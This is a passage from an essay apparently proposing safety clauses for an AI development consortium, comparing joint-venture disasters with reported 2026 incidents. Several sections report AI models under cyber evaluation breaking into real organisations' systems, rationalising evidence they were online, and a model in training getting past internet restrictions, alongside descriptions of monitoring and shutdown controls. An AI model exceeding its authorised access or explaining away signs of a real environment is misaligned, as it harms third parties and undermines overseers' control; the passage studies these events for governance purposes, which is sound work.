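Anadarko still had to pay a penalty, because the US Clean Water Act makes the owner of an offshore well liable for a spill whether or not it was at fault. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2015) relayed a Reuters report that Barbier considered Anadarko part of the "polluting enterprise" because of its 25% stake.

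Barbier could have fined Anadarko up to $1,100 for each of the 3.19 million barrels spilled, about $3.5 billion in all, and the government wanted more than $1 billion. He chose $50 a barrel, or $159.5 million. OE Digital's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine* lists the six factors he weighed, including the seriousness of the spill and Anadarko's culpability. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, he reasoned that Anadarko's lack of culpability counted for more than the seriousness of the spill because such penalties exist mainly to punish and deter.

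Anadarko argued that a heavy penalty might lead minority partners to seek a larger role offshore, which could complicate decisions about drilling and safety. Barbier rejected this argument, according to Law in Action's *Anadarko Fined for Gulf of Mexico Spill*. Anadarko had a point about emergencies, when a rig needs one person in charge, but a partner can ask for a second opinion on a well's design months earlier without taking control of the rig.

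BP's partners, MOEX and Anadarko, paid BP far more than they paid in penalties. gCaptain's *Anadarko ordered to pay $159.5 million for Deepwater Horizon spill* reports that MOEX paid BP over $1 billion in 2011 for its share of the costs and settled pollution claims for another $90 million. Anadarko paid BP $4 billion. BP eventually put the cost of the spill at about $65 billion, so both partners paid much less than their ownership shares of that cost.

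A partner that bears only part of an accident's cost has less reason to check the operator's plans. Suppose Anadarko could have paid engineers $5 million to review BP's plans, and the review would have cut the chance of a blowout by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving on a $65 billion accident is $65 million, but Anadarko's share would have been only about $4 million. The review would have been best for the three partners together, but Anadarko would have lost money on it.

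### The Fundão dam: two owners in control

The Fundão dam held back waste from an iron ore mine near Mariana, in south-eastern Brazil. Samarco owned and ran the dam. The Brazilian mining company Vale owned half of Samarco, and a Brazilian subsidiary of the mining company BHP owned the other half (Browne Jacobson, *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*). The dam collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing 19 people and releasing tens of millions of cubic metres of waste, which polluted the length of the Doce river.

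A panel of engineers hired by a law firm on behalf of the three companies reported in 2016 that Samarco had moved part of the dam back over soft, wet waste and then kept building upwards. Cracks had appeared in that part of the dam in August 2014, a warning more than a year before the collapse.

*Municipio de Mariana -v- BHP Group (judgment and summary)* (2025) deals with BHP's part in this. Over 600,000 people had sued the company in the English High Court, and in November 2025 Mrs Justice O'Farrell found it liable under Brazilian law on two grounds, control and fault.

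Brazilian law obliges a "polluter" to repair environmental damage regardless of fault. According to Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants' favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment*, BHP counted as a polluter because, together with Vale, it was Samarco's controlling shareholder and "directing mind". Samarco's separate legal personality therefore did not give BHP the protection that the International Tin Council's had given its member states.

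O'Farrell found that the dam was foreseeably unstable and that a proper risk assessment would have revealed this, according to Hill Dickinson's *English High Court holds BHP liable for Brazilian environmental law breach*. She held that Samarco should not have kept raising the dam when it was unsafe. O Dia's *Justiça inglesa nega novo recurso de mineradora sobre caso Mariana* (2026) reports that she concluded BHP knew of the risks before the collapse.

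The High Court refused BHP permission to appeal the ruling in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal refused it on 6 May, finding "ample evidence" for O'Farrell's conclusions (Malay Mail, *UK court blocks BHP appeal over 2015 Brazil dam collapse liability*, 2026). The decision does not set a general rule for joint ventures, because O'Farrell applied Brazilian law to events in Brazil. An English or American court applying its own law might treat a shareholder with half the votes more leniently.

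Samarco's owners have paid a great deal, mostly in Brazil. In October 2024, they and Samarco signed a R$170 billion (about $32 billion) settlement with the Brazilian authorities. BHP, one of the owners, says more than 625,000 people have received payments.

The English claimants sued BHP because it was listed on a British stock exchange at the time of the disaster. BHP tried and failed to bring Vale into the case, but the two companies then agreed to share any English damages equally, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Justiça britânica condena BHP por desastre de barragem de Mariana* (2025). The claimants could pursue one owner for the loss and leave the owners to split the damages, as under joint and several liability.

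The claimants are still waiting for compensation. The trial on their losses should begin in April 2027, and in 2025 BHP expected a final stage to settle the amounts to run into 2028 or 2029. *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed to consider which law firm should represent 442,000 of the claimants.

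After the collapse, BHP changed how it supervises ventures it does not run. In its annual reports, BHP describes a dedicated team for its non-operated mines and a company standard for managing them. It also warns that partners may not adopt BHP's safety standards. A team like this can get better information from a venture, but BHP still needs votes on the venture's board to act on what it learns.

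Anadarko stayed out of operations and received a small penalty, while BHP shared control and was liable for everything. This doesn't show that investors can limit their liability by staying uninvolved, because the courts applied different laws. Brazil's definition of a polluter includes those who cause damage indirectly, so BHP might still have been liable if it had ignored the dam. BHP certainly had the power to insist on a proper stability analysis in 2014, whereas it is doubtful that Anadarko could have stopped BP in 2010.

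### Urenco: joint control and a stolen design

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations with centrifuges that can also make material for bombs. Its founding treaty, the Treaty of Almelo, therefore put a Joint Committee of the British, Dutch and West German governments in charge of exports, secrecy rules and transfers of technology. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies share the remaining third.

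Unanimity gave each government real power over policy. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament resisted a contract to supply fuel to Brazil because it wanted stricter controls on plutonium from the spent fuel. Britain and West Germany were ready to go ahead but had to negotiate.

A veto could not stop a theft that the committee did not know about. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent over two weeks at the Almelo plant, where he helped translate secret German documents on a newer centrifuge.

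Frits Veerman, a colleague of A. Q. Khan, grew suspicious and told his superiors at FDO, who did not follow up his warning properly. In 1975 FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work after Dutch officials became concerned, but he left for Pakistan at the end of that year with centrifuge designs and suppliers' names, which Pakistan used in its nuclear weapons programme. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

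American intelligence, though outside the partnership, may have known more than the British and German governments did. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that American intelligence had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him, but his account is hard to confirm.

A 1980 Dutch government report concluded that Pakistan had probably gained important centrifuge knowledge through Khan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court quashed the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Neither Urenco nor FDO compensated the countries endangered by the spread of the technology, and it is hard to see which court could have ordered them to.

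Urenco's centrifuge designs leaked again in the late 1980s, when engineers who had worked for MAN, a German contractor on the centrifuges, sold designs to Iraq. As with Khan, the leak came through a contractor, one level below the companies that the treaty partners supervised most closely.

The International Atomic Energy Agency later asked a group of experts, led by its former head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, whether multinational plants made the spread of nuclear weapons more or less likely. The group described effects in both directions in its 2005 report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Staff from several countries watch one another, and a host that wants to divert material or seize the plant has to deceive its partners or break with them openly. But people from more countries may also learn how to build the machines and take that knowledge home.

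The second danger depends on what partners share. Pellaud's group contrasted Urenco with Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France that Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran invested in. Eurodif's foreign investors had a claim on its fuel, but only France held the technology. A partner could therefore own part of the plant without learning how to copy it. Urenco's owners later took a similar approach when they agreed to supply centrifuges for plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", which the customer may run but not open.

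An AI consortium could likewise let members use a model without giving them its weights. There would then be fewer places to steal the weights from, but members would rely more on what the developer tells them about the model's abilities, unless some of their staff could test it at the secure site. Pellaud's group made fairly cautious recommendations, all voluntary, ranging from stronger supply contracts to new jointly owned plants.

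### One contractor and four AI developers

The most recent case is the closest in subject to an AI consortium, though it involves customers of a shared supplier rather than co-owners. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees, builds simulated computer networks where developers measure how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. During such tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations.

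Irregular had built the test environment. In its instructions, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of it.

Nobody noticed the incidents for months. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments, an unrelated breach that prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

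Such incidents are hard to find by chance. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had caused the three incidents. Someone who read the records of 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The search also missed some records. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

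The supplier, Irregular, then told the developers concerned in late July, Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July, and Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

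On 7 August, Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, but a spokesperson declined to go into details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A week later, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It said it had timed the account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly. Irregular's loyalty to its customers was understandable, but it left the public with an incomplete list for another five weeks. The Record also criticised Irregular for not giving the total number of incidents.

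The companies divided the blame without any formal process. OpenAI pointed to a misconfigured test environment and promised to review its approach to outside testing. Irregular admitted to "human oversight" in one scenario, where an invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic accepted that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections and monitored the tests better, and decided to treat the repairs as its own responsibility.

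Anthropic also described the incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It later withdrew much of that judgment after finding, in a second, more thorough assessment, that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The developer was responsible for how the models had behaved, even though the supplier's mistake had given them the opportunity. A consortium that accepted the first explanation might have replaced its contractor and left the models unchanged.

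It is not publicly known whether anyone has compensated the organisations whose systems the models entered. Martin asked the companies whether any of those organisations were considering legal action and got no answer. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate, with wide access to records and staff, but no regulator ordered the investigation.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that live monitoring helps. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some went beyond what it had authorised. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring caught unusual data transfers on 28 July and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. However, the institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Its test was also still running when it raised the alarm, while Irregular's tests had ended long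 before anyone reviewed them.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could notice | Who could stop it | Who had to explain | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo well | BP and its contractors; the partners at most had data | BP and the rig's crew | BP, its contractors and the partners, in American courts | Mostly BP; the partners paid less than their shares |
| Fundão dam | Samarco; both owners through its board | Samarco, or its owners | Samarco and its owners in Brazil; BHP in England | Samarco, Vale and BHP; English damages undecided |
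| Urenco and Khan | FDO and the Dutch authorities | FDO and the Dutch authorities | The Dutch government, to its parliament | Nobody inside the venture |
| Irregular's tests | Irregular and each developer | Irregular for all the tests; each developer for its own | Nobody by clear legal duty; companies published accounts | Not publicly known |

In three of the four cases, someone had relevant information before the worst of the harm. BP's crew had pressure readings that should have alarmed them, Samarco's engineers had seen cracks, and Veerman had reported Khan. Another owner would have helped only if it had received the information, understood it and been able to act on it. BHP comes closest to meeting these conditions, but the dam still collapsed, so joint control is evidently not enough when both owners want the mine to keep producing.

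The power to stop the work usually lay with the organisation closest to it. Urenco's governments had strong vetoes over exports, but only FDO or the Dutch authorities could have barred Khan from the documents. Irregular could have disconnected every customer's test at once, while Anthropic could halt only its own tests and had to rely on Irregular to warn Anthropic's competitors.

Explanations came late and mostly because an outsider demanded them. BHP's explanation appeared in an English court judgment ten years after the dam collapsed, but ITER's regulator got answers before the weld was made. The AI companies published their accounts faster than any court would have obtained them, but they chose what to include and when to publish. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that customers be able to find out, months after a test, whether a fault had affected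 it. That would help a customer but not the owner of a website that the model had attacked.

The cases cannot show how the number of members affects safety. They involve two owners, three owners, three governments and four known customers, and none resembles a consortium of twenty. All four also come from a search for failures. Thousands of shared oil wells and mines have operated without a disaster, but no long trial has examined why. Even if ventures with one owner and ventures with several failed equally often, a search for failures would still turn up many partners who did not look closely enough.

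### The lack of accident rates

It would be more informative to compare accident rates in ventures a company operates with rates in ventures it does not, but no such study appears to be public. The data are poor because companies generally count accidents only at sites they run. BHP's safety figures for the year to June 2016 show no deaths at its operated sites, although 19 people had died at Samarco, a venture it did not operate.

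Better figures would still be hard to interpret. Companies often share projects because of the expense or risk, so deep-water wells are more likely than shallow ones to have several owners. A higher accident rate in shared wells might be due to the depth of the water rather than shared ownership. Researchers would need to compare similar projects, or find a change in the law that affected only some owners.

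*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines how a change in parent companies' liability affected industrial pollution in the United States. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is directly liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution only if the parent took part in running the polluting plant. This gave parents in some parts of the country more protection than lower courts there had allowed. Compared with other subsidiaries, those affected by the ruling increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution.

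The subsidiaries in that study were not joint ventures, and everyday emissions differ from rare disasters. But the finding supports the concern that owners spend less on safety when they expect somebody else to pay. It also suggests that tying liability to control is risky, because a consortium's members could then save money by knowing less about what happens on their own site.

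## Writing safety oversight into a consortium agreement

A consortium agreement can oblige members to receive safety information and act on it. Companies that share an oil field or a mine already use contracts to settle who must consent, who may inspect and who can replace the operator. Those contracts mostly protect the partners' money. Founders of an AI consortium would have to adapt them to a hazard that can appear within weeks, while a model is still in training.

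### Approval before training

Most joint-venture contracts list "reserved matters", decisions that managers cannot take without the partners' consent, usually including the annual budget, large loans and the sale of the business. An AI consortium should add the start of any training run above a set amount of compute. Neither the EU's approval list for gigafactories nor MacAskill's draft treaty includes this. The partners could then block a run before it starts, but the reserved matter would not let them stop one already under way.

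A developer could avoid the consent requirement by splitting a training run. If consent is necessary above 10²⁶ operations, the developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵, pause, and train it with the same amount again without asking anyone. The limit should therefore count all the compute that has gone into a model, wherever the developer bought it. Some contracts also treat a partner that misses the deadline as having agreed, which is convenient for approving a drilling budget but unsafe for approving a training run.

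Members also need evidence to base their consent on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it.

In the hypothetical case, the laboratory might claim that training its model will cause no serious harm outside the site. It could support this by arguing that the model cannot take over an industrial control system or, if it can, that it cannot reach the internet. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as test results or a failed attempt by hired attackers to break out. A government with few experts could then see which claim mattered most and ask about that one.

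On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

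All those managers work for OpenAI. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. A consortium could also give a veto to someone the developer doesn't employ. Even then, a safety case can address every hazard it lists but omit the one that matters. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers may learn little from test results about settings they didn't test.

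### Seeing what the developer sees

Partners in an oil field can normally audit the operator's accounts for a year or two afterwards, mainly to check what it charged them. In an AI consortium, audit and information rights should cover test results, monitoring alerts, records of what the model did and private interviews with staff. These rights help members notice a problem and later help an inquiry explain it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, so that the records survive an incident intact.

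These rights fail when the developer controls what the auditor sees. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of a new model (METR, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

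The agreements that followed differ greatly. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the one Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed four on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms. Here are two terms from each company.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
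| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged papers and model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; it can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
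| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected models | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the pledge, while OpenAI's agreements fall well short of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff the team may speak to. A critic says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

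One of Apollo's terms is worth copying. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. With a similar term in the consortium agreement, members could at least see where the gaps in the findings were.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In a consortium, the members could choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. The members would also need enough evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and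 points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

### A committee with its own money

Someone has to read the evaluators' reports, so founders could appoint a safety committee of, say, five people for fixed terms, with their own staff and a budget that the board cannot cut. Without its own money, the committee would depend on the operator for every test. The leading cluster of 2028 would cost $340 million a month, so a 1% levy would give the committee $3.4 million a month. The committee would be responsible for noticing danger and, if the agreement let it halt a run, for stopping that danger.

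The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a similar committee. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: the company's internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

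The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) also notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. If members of a consortium wrote the same four layers into their contract, each could enforce them against the others, which nobody can do under the accord.

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company already had a board safety committee, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes as having an effective right to halt a release. That right did not help in July, when models OpenAI had not released broke into another company's systems. A consortium's committee would need authority over models from the start of training.

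### Stopping and restarting a run

Many drilling and construction companies let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous. An AI consortium could give the same authority to the developer's engineer on duty, the operator's control room and a committee member on call. They would need clear conditions for using it. AI companies' safety policies already set conditions for halting development and usually require tests during training, before release and afterwards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

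A usable threshold for stopping a run might be that the model takes over a simulated waterworks in at least two of ten attempts. If the contract mentions only "serious concerns", the people on duty will argue about the wording while the run continues. A developer may also want to raise the threshold once its model has reached it, so any change to a threshold should be a reserved matter, which the developer cannot decide alone.

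OpenAI's targets give an idea of how quickly a developer could pause an activity. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff should pause the activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

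By November OpenAI also had a central system, Control Room, that stops a model within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier research models also stop if Control Room breaks down, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

OpenAI halted training in September after a model in training got past its internet restrictions. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and training resumed on 1 October. (Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the breach to 2 September, but an 11-day halt fits IT之家's date of 20 September.) OpenAI alone decided when to restart. In a consortium, a few people could stop a run, but restarting it should take more of them, for the same reasons that apply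 to shut-off switches.

### When the operator fails

An operator might ignore a stop order or be unable to carry it out. Banks that finance power stations and toll roads often have "step-in rights", which let them temporarily take over a failing company's contracts. A consortium could similarly name a standby operator with the right to enter the site and pause the machines. The standby could do this only with trained staff and working passwords, so it would need regular drills. The host state would also have to promise to let the standby's staff in.

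Permanently removing the operator takes longer. Oil agreements usually let partners dismiss an operator that goes bankrupt or commits a serious breach and fails to correct it in time. If the operator had a month to correct a breach, a third of the laboratory's three-month rental would pass before the partners could dismiss it. Removal is therefore mainly a consequence for past conduct, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires. It fails if the operator is also a large shareholder and can vote on its own dismissal.

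### Release, access and exit

Finishing a training run should not give the developer permission to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and release. A consortium could require a new safety case at each stage, and committee approval before any copy of the weights left the site. The approval requirement should also cover unfinished versions saved during training, because a copy from last week may be nearly as dangerous as today's.

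Members that never receive the weights may still want to train their own systems on an approved model's answers, which could spread a fault in that model to models outside the site. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking what a misaligned model has produced and where that material has gone. If the agreement required members to keep the same records, they could trace the fault and remove its effects.

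A member that leaves should lose access to the machines but stay liable for the models it helped approve, perhaps for five years. If the exit terms are too lenient, members may leave as soon as an accident looks likely, but if they are too harsh, a worried government may stay and keep funding work it thinks unsafe. The other members should also have to approve the buyer of a departing member's share, because otherwise a hostile state could join by buying it.

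### After an incident

A reporting clause could give the operator one hour to tell the committee about an incident, 12 hours to tell every member and 72 hours to warn any outsiders at risk. A full written account might follow within 30 days. These deadlines help people notice incidents and ensure that somebody explains them. The clock should start with the alert rather than when the operator "becomes aware" of the incident, because otherwise an operator that never checks its alerts would never miss a deadline.

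The parties to a consortium usually agree in advance who bears a loss. In many oil agreements, the partners pay for the operator's ordinary mistakes in proportion to their shares, and the operator bears the whole loss only if it was grossly negligent or deliberately committed misconduct. This indemnity helps the operator but gives an injured outsider no claim. An AI consortium should add a clause that lets outsiders claim directly.

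If the water companies lost $1 billion and the consortium had $300 million of insurance, the five governments would owe the other $700 million, or $140 million each. If one refused to pay, joint and several liability would raise the others' bills to $175 million each. Insurance can also leave losses uncovered if its limit is low or it excludes cyberattacks, so the committee should read the policy before each large run.

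### A Friday night

Suppose the laboratory in the hypothetical case is training a model on 20,000 chips, rented at $2 per chip per hour. During an automatic test at 23:10 on a Friday, the model takes over a simulated waterworks in three of ten attempts, exceeding the laboratory's own limit of two.

If the agreement has no safety terms, the result goes into the laboratory's log. The night engineer suspects a faulty test and writes to her manager. The operator sees only normal power use. On Saturday the manager repeats the test and gets four out of ten, but a pause would cost the laboratory nearly $1 million a day in rent, so he waits for the director. On Sunday evening they decide to finish the current phase first.

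By 23:10 on Monday the run has used another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3% of the planned total, and a routine backup has copied the weights to another country. Nobody has broken the agreement, even though none of the five governments knows about the test.

Under the terms above, the alert goes at once to the laboratory's engineer, the operator's control room and the committee member on call. Nobody can show by 23:40 that the alarm is false, so the operator stops the run, locks the weights and preserves the records. By 11:10 on Saturday, all five governments and the host's regulator have received a brief notice. The embedded evaluators repeat the test on isolated machines that afternoon and also get four out of ten.

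On Sunday they interview the engineers and learn that the score jumped after the laboratory added hacking exercises to the training. The laboratory proposes to go back to Wednesday's version and leave the exercises out. On Monday the committee reads the revised safety case and asks for one more test. At 23:10 the chips are still idle, at a cost of about $2.9 million.

The laboratory needs the committee's written approval and the votes of four governments to restart the run after a real alarm. If each government has a 95% chance of agreeing to a safe restart, at least four will agree 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance of wrongly agreeing to a dangerous restart, at least four will agree 9% of the time. The committee can restart the run without the governments' votes if the evaluators find that the test was faulty.

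| | Agreement silent on safety | Agreement with these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The laboratory's night engineer | The laboratory, the operator and the committee, at the same moment |
| Who stops the run | Only the laboratory, which would pay for the pause | The operator, after 30 minutes, on a standing order |
| Who restarts it | The laboratory, if it ever stopped | The committee and four of five governments; the committee alone after a false alarm |
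| Who explains | Nobody, unless harm leads to a court case or an inquiry | The laboratory and the operator, to the committee and all five governments |
| Who pays | The laboratory for a pause; victims must find somebody to sue | A common fund for idle chips if the laboratory reported on time; insurance and then the members for harm to outsiders |

The second agreement works because someone thought to test the model on a waterworks. A dangerous ability that nobody had tested for would not have set off an alert. The terms also could not physically prevent the host state from having the machines restarted.

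### Two objections

A government might stop a run for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, one of the five governments might have a national company that competes with the laboratory. A week's halt would cost about $6.7 million at this site and nearly $80 million on the leading cluster of 2028, so a government could win concessions just by threatening one.

A time limit would reduce the problem. A stop ordered by a single government might lapse after 72 hours unless the committee found that the evidence justified extending it. The government would have to give its reasons in writing, and a member with a competing model could be barred from voting on the extension. Fines are riskier because a government that feared one would be more likely to wait for someone else to object, so fines should apply only when bad faith is proven.

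The other objection is that a safety committee can lead everyone else to shift responsibility onto it. Engineers may stop worrying because they expect the committee to check their work, while the committee may approve whatever they send because it lacks the time to review it properly. After an accident, the laboratory could cite the committee's approval in its defence, and the committee could blame the data the laboratory gave it.

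OpenAI's guidelines address part of this by keeping the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case after others have approved it. A consortium agreement could likewise state that the committee's approval never relieves the developer or the operator of its duties. Each committee member should sign an opinion explaining their reasons, and the committee should publish how often it refuses or delays a run. If the committee approved forty runs in a row, the consortium's members would have good reason to ask an outsider to review a few of its decisions, although such a record would not necessarily mean the committee had been careless.

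The committee also depends on staff who are willing to report problems to it. This autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the July break-in, apparently over how they had shared information with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi expects them to make others more cautious. A consortium agreement could protect anyone who speaks to the committee or the evaluators, and require the laboratory to accept that protection before it rents any chips.
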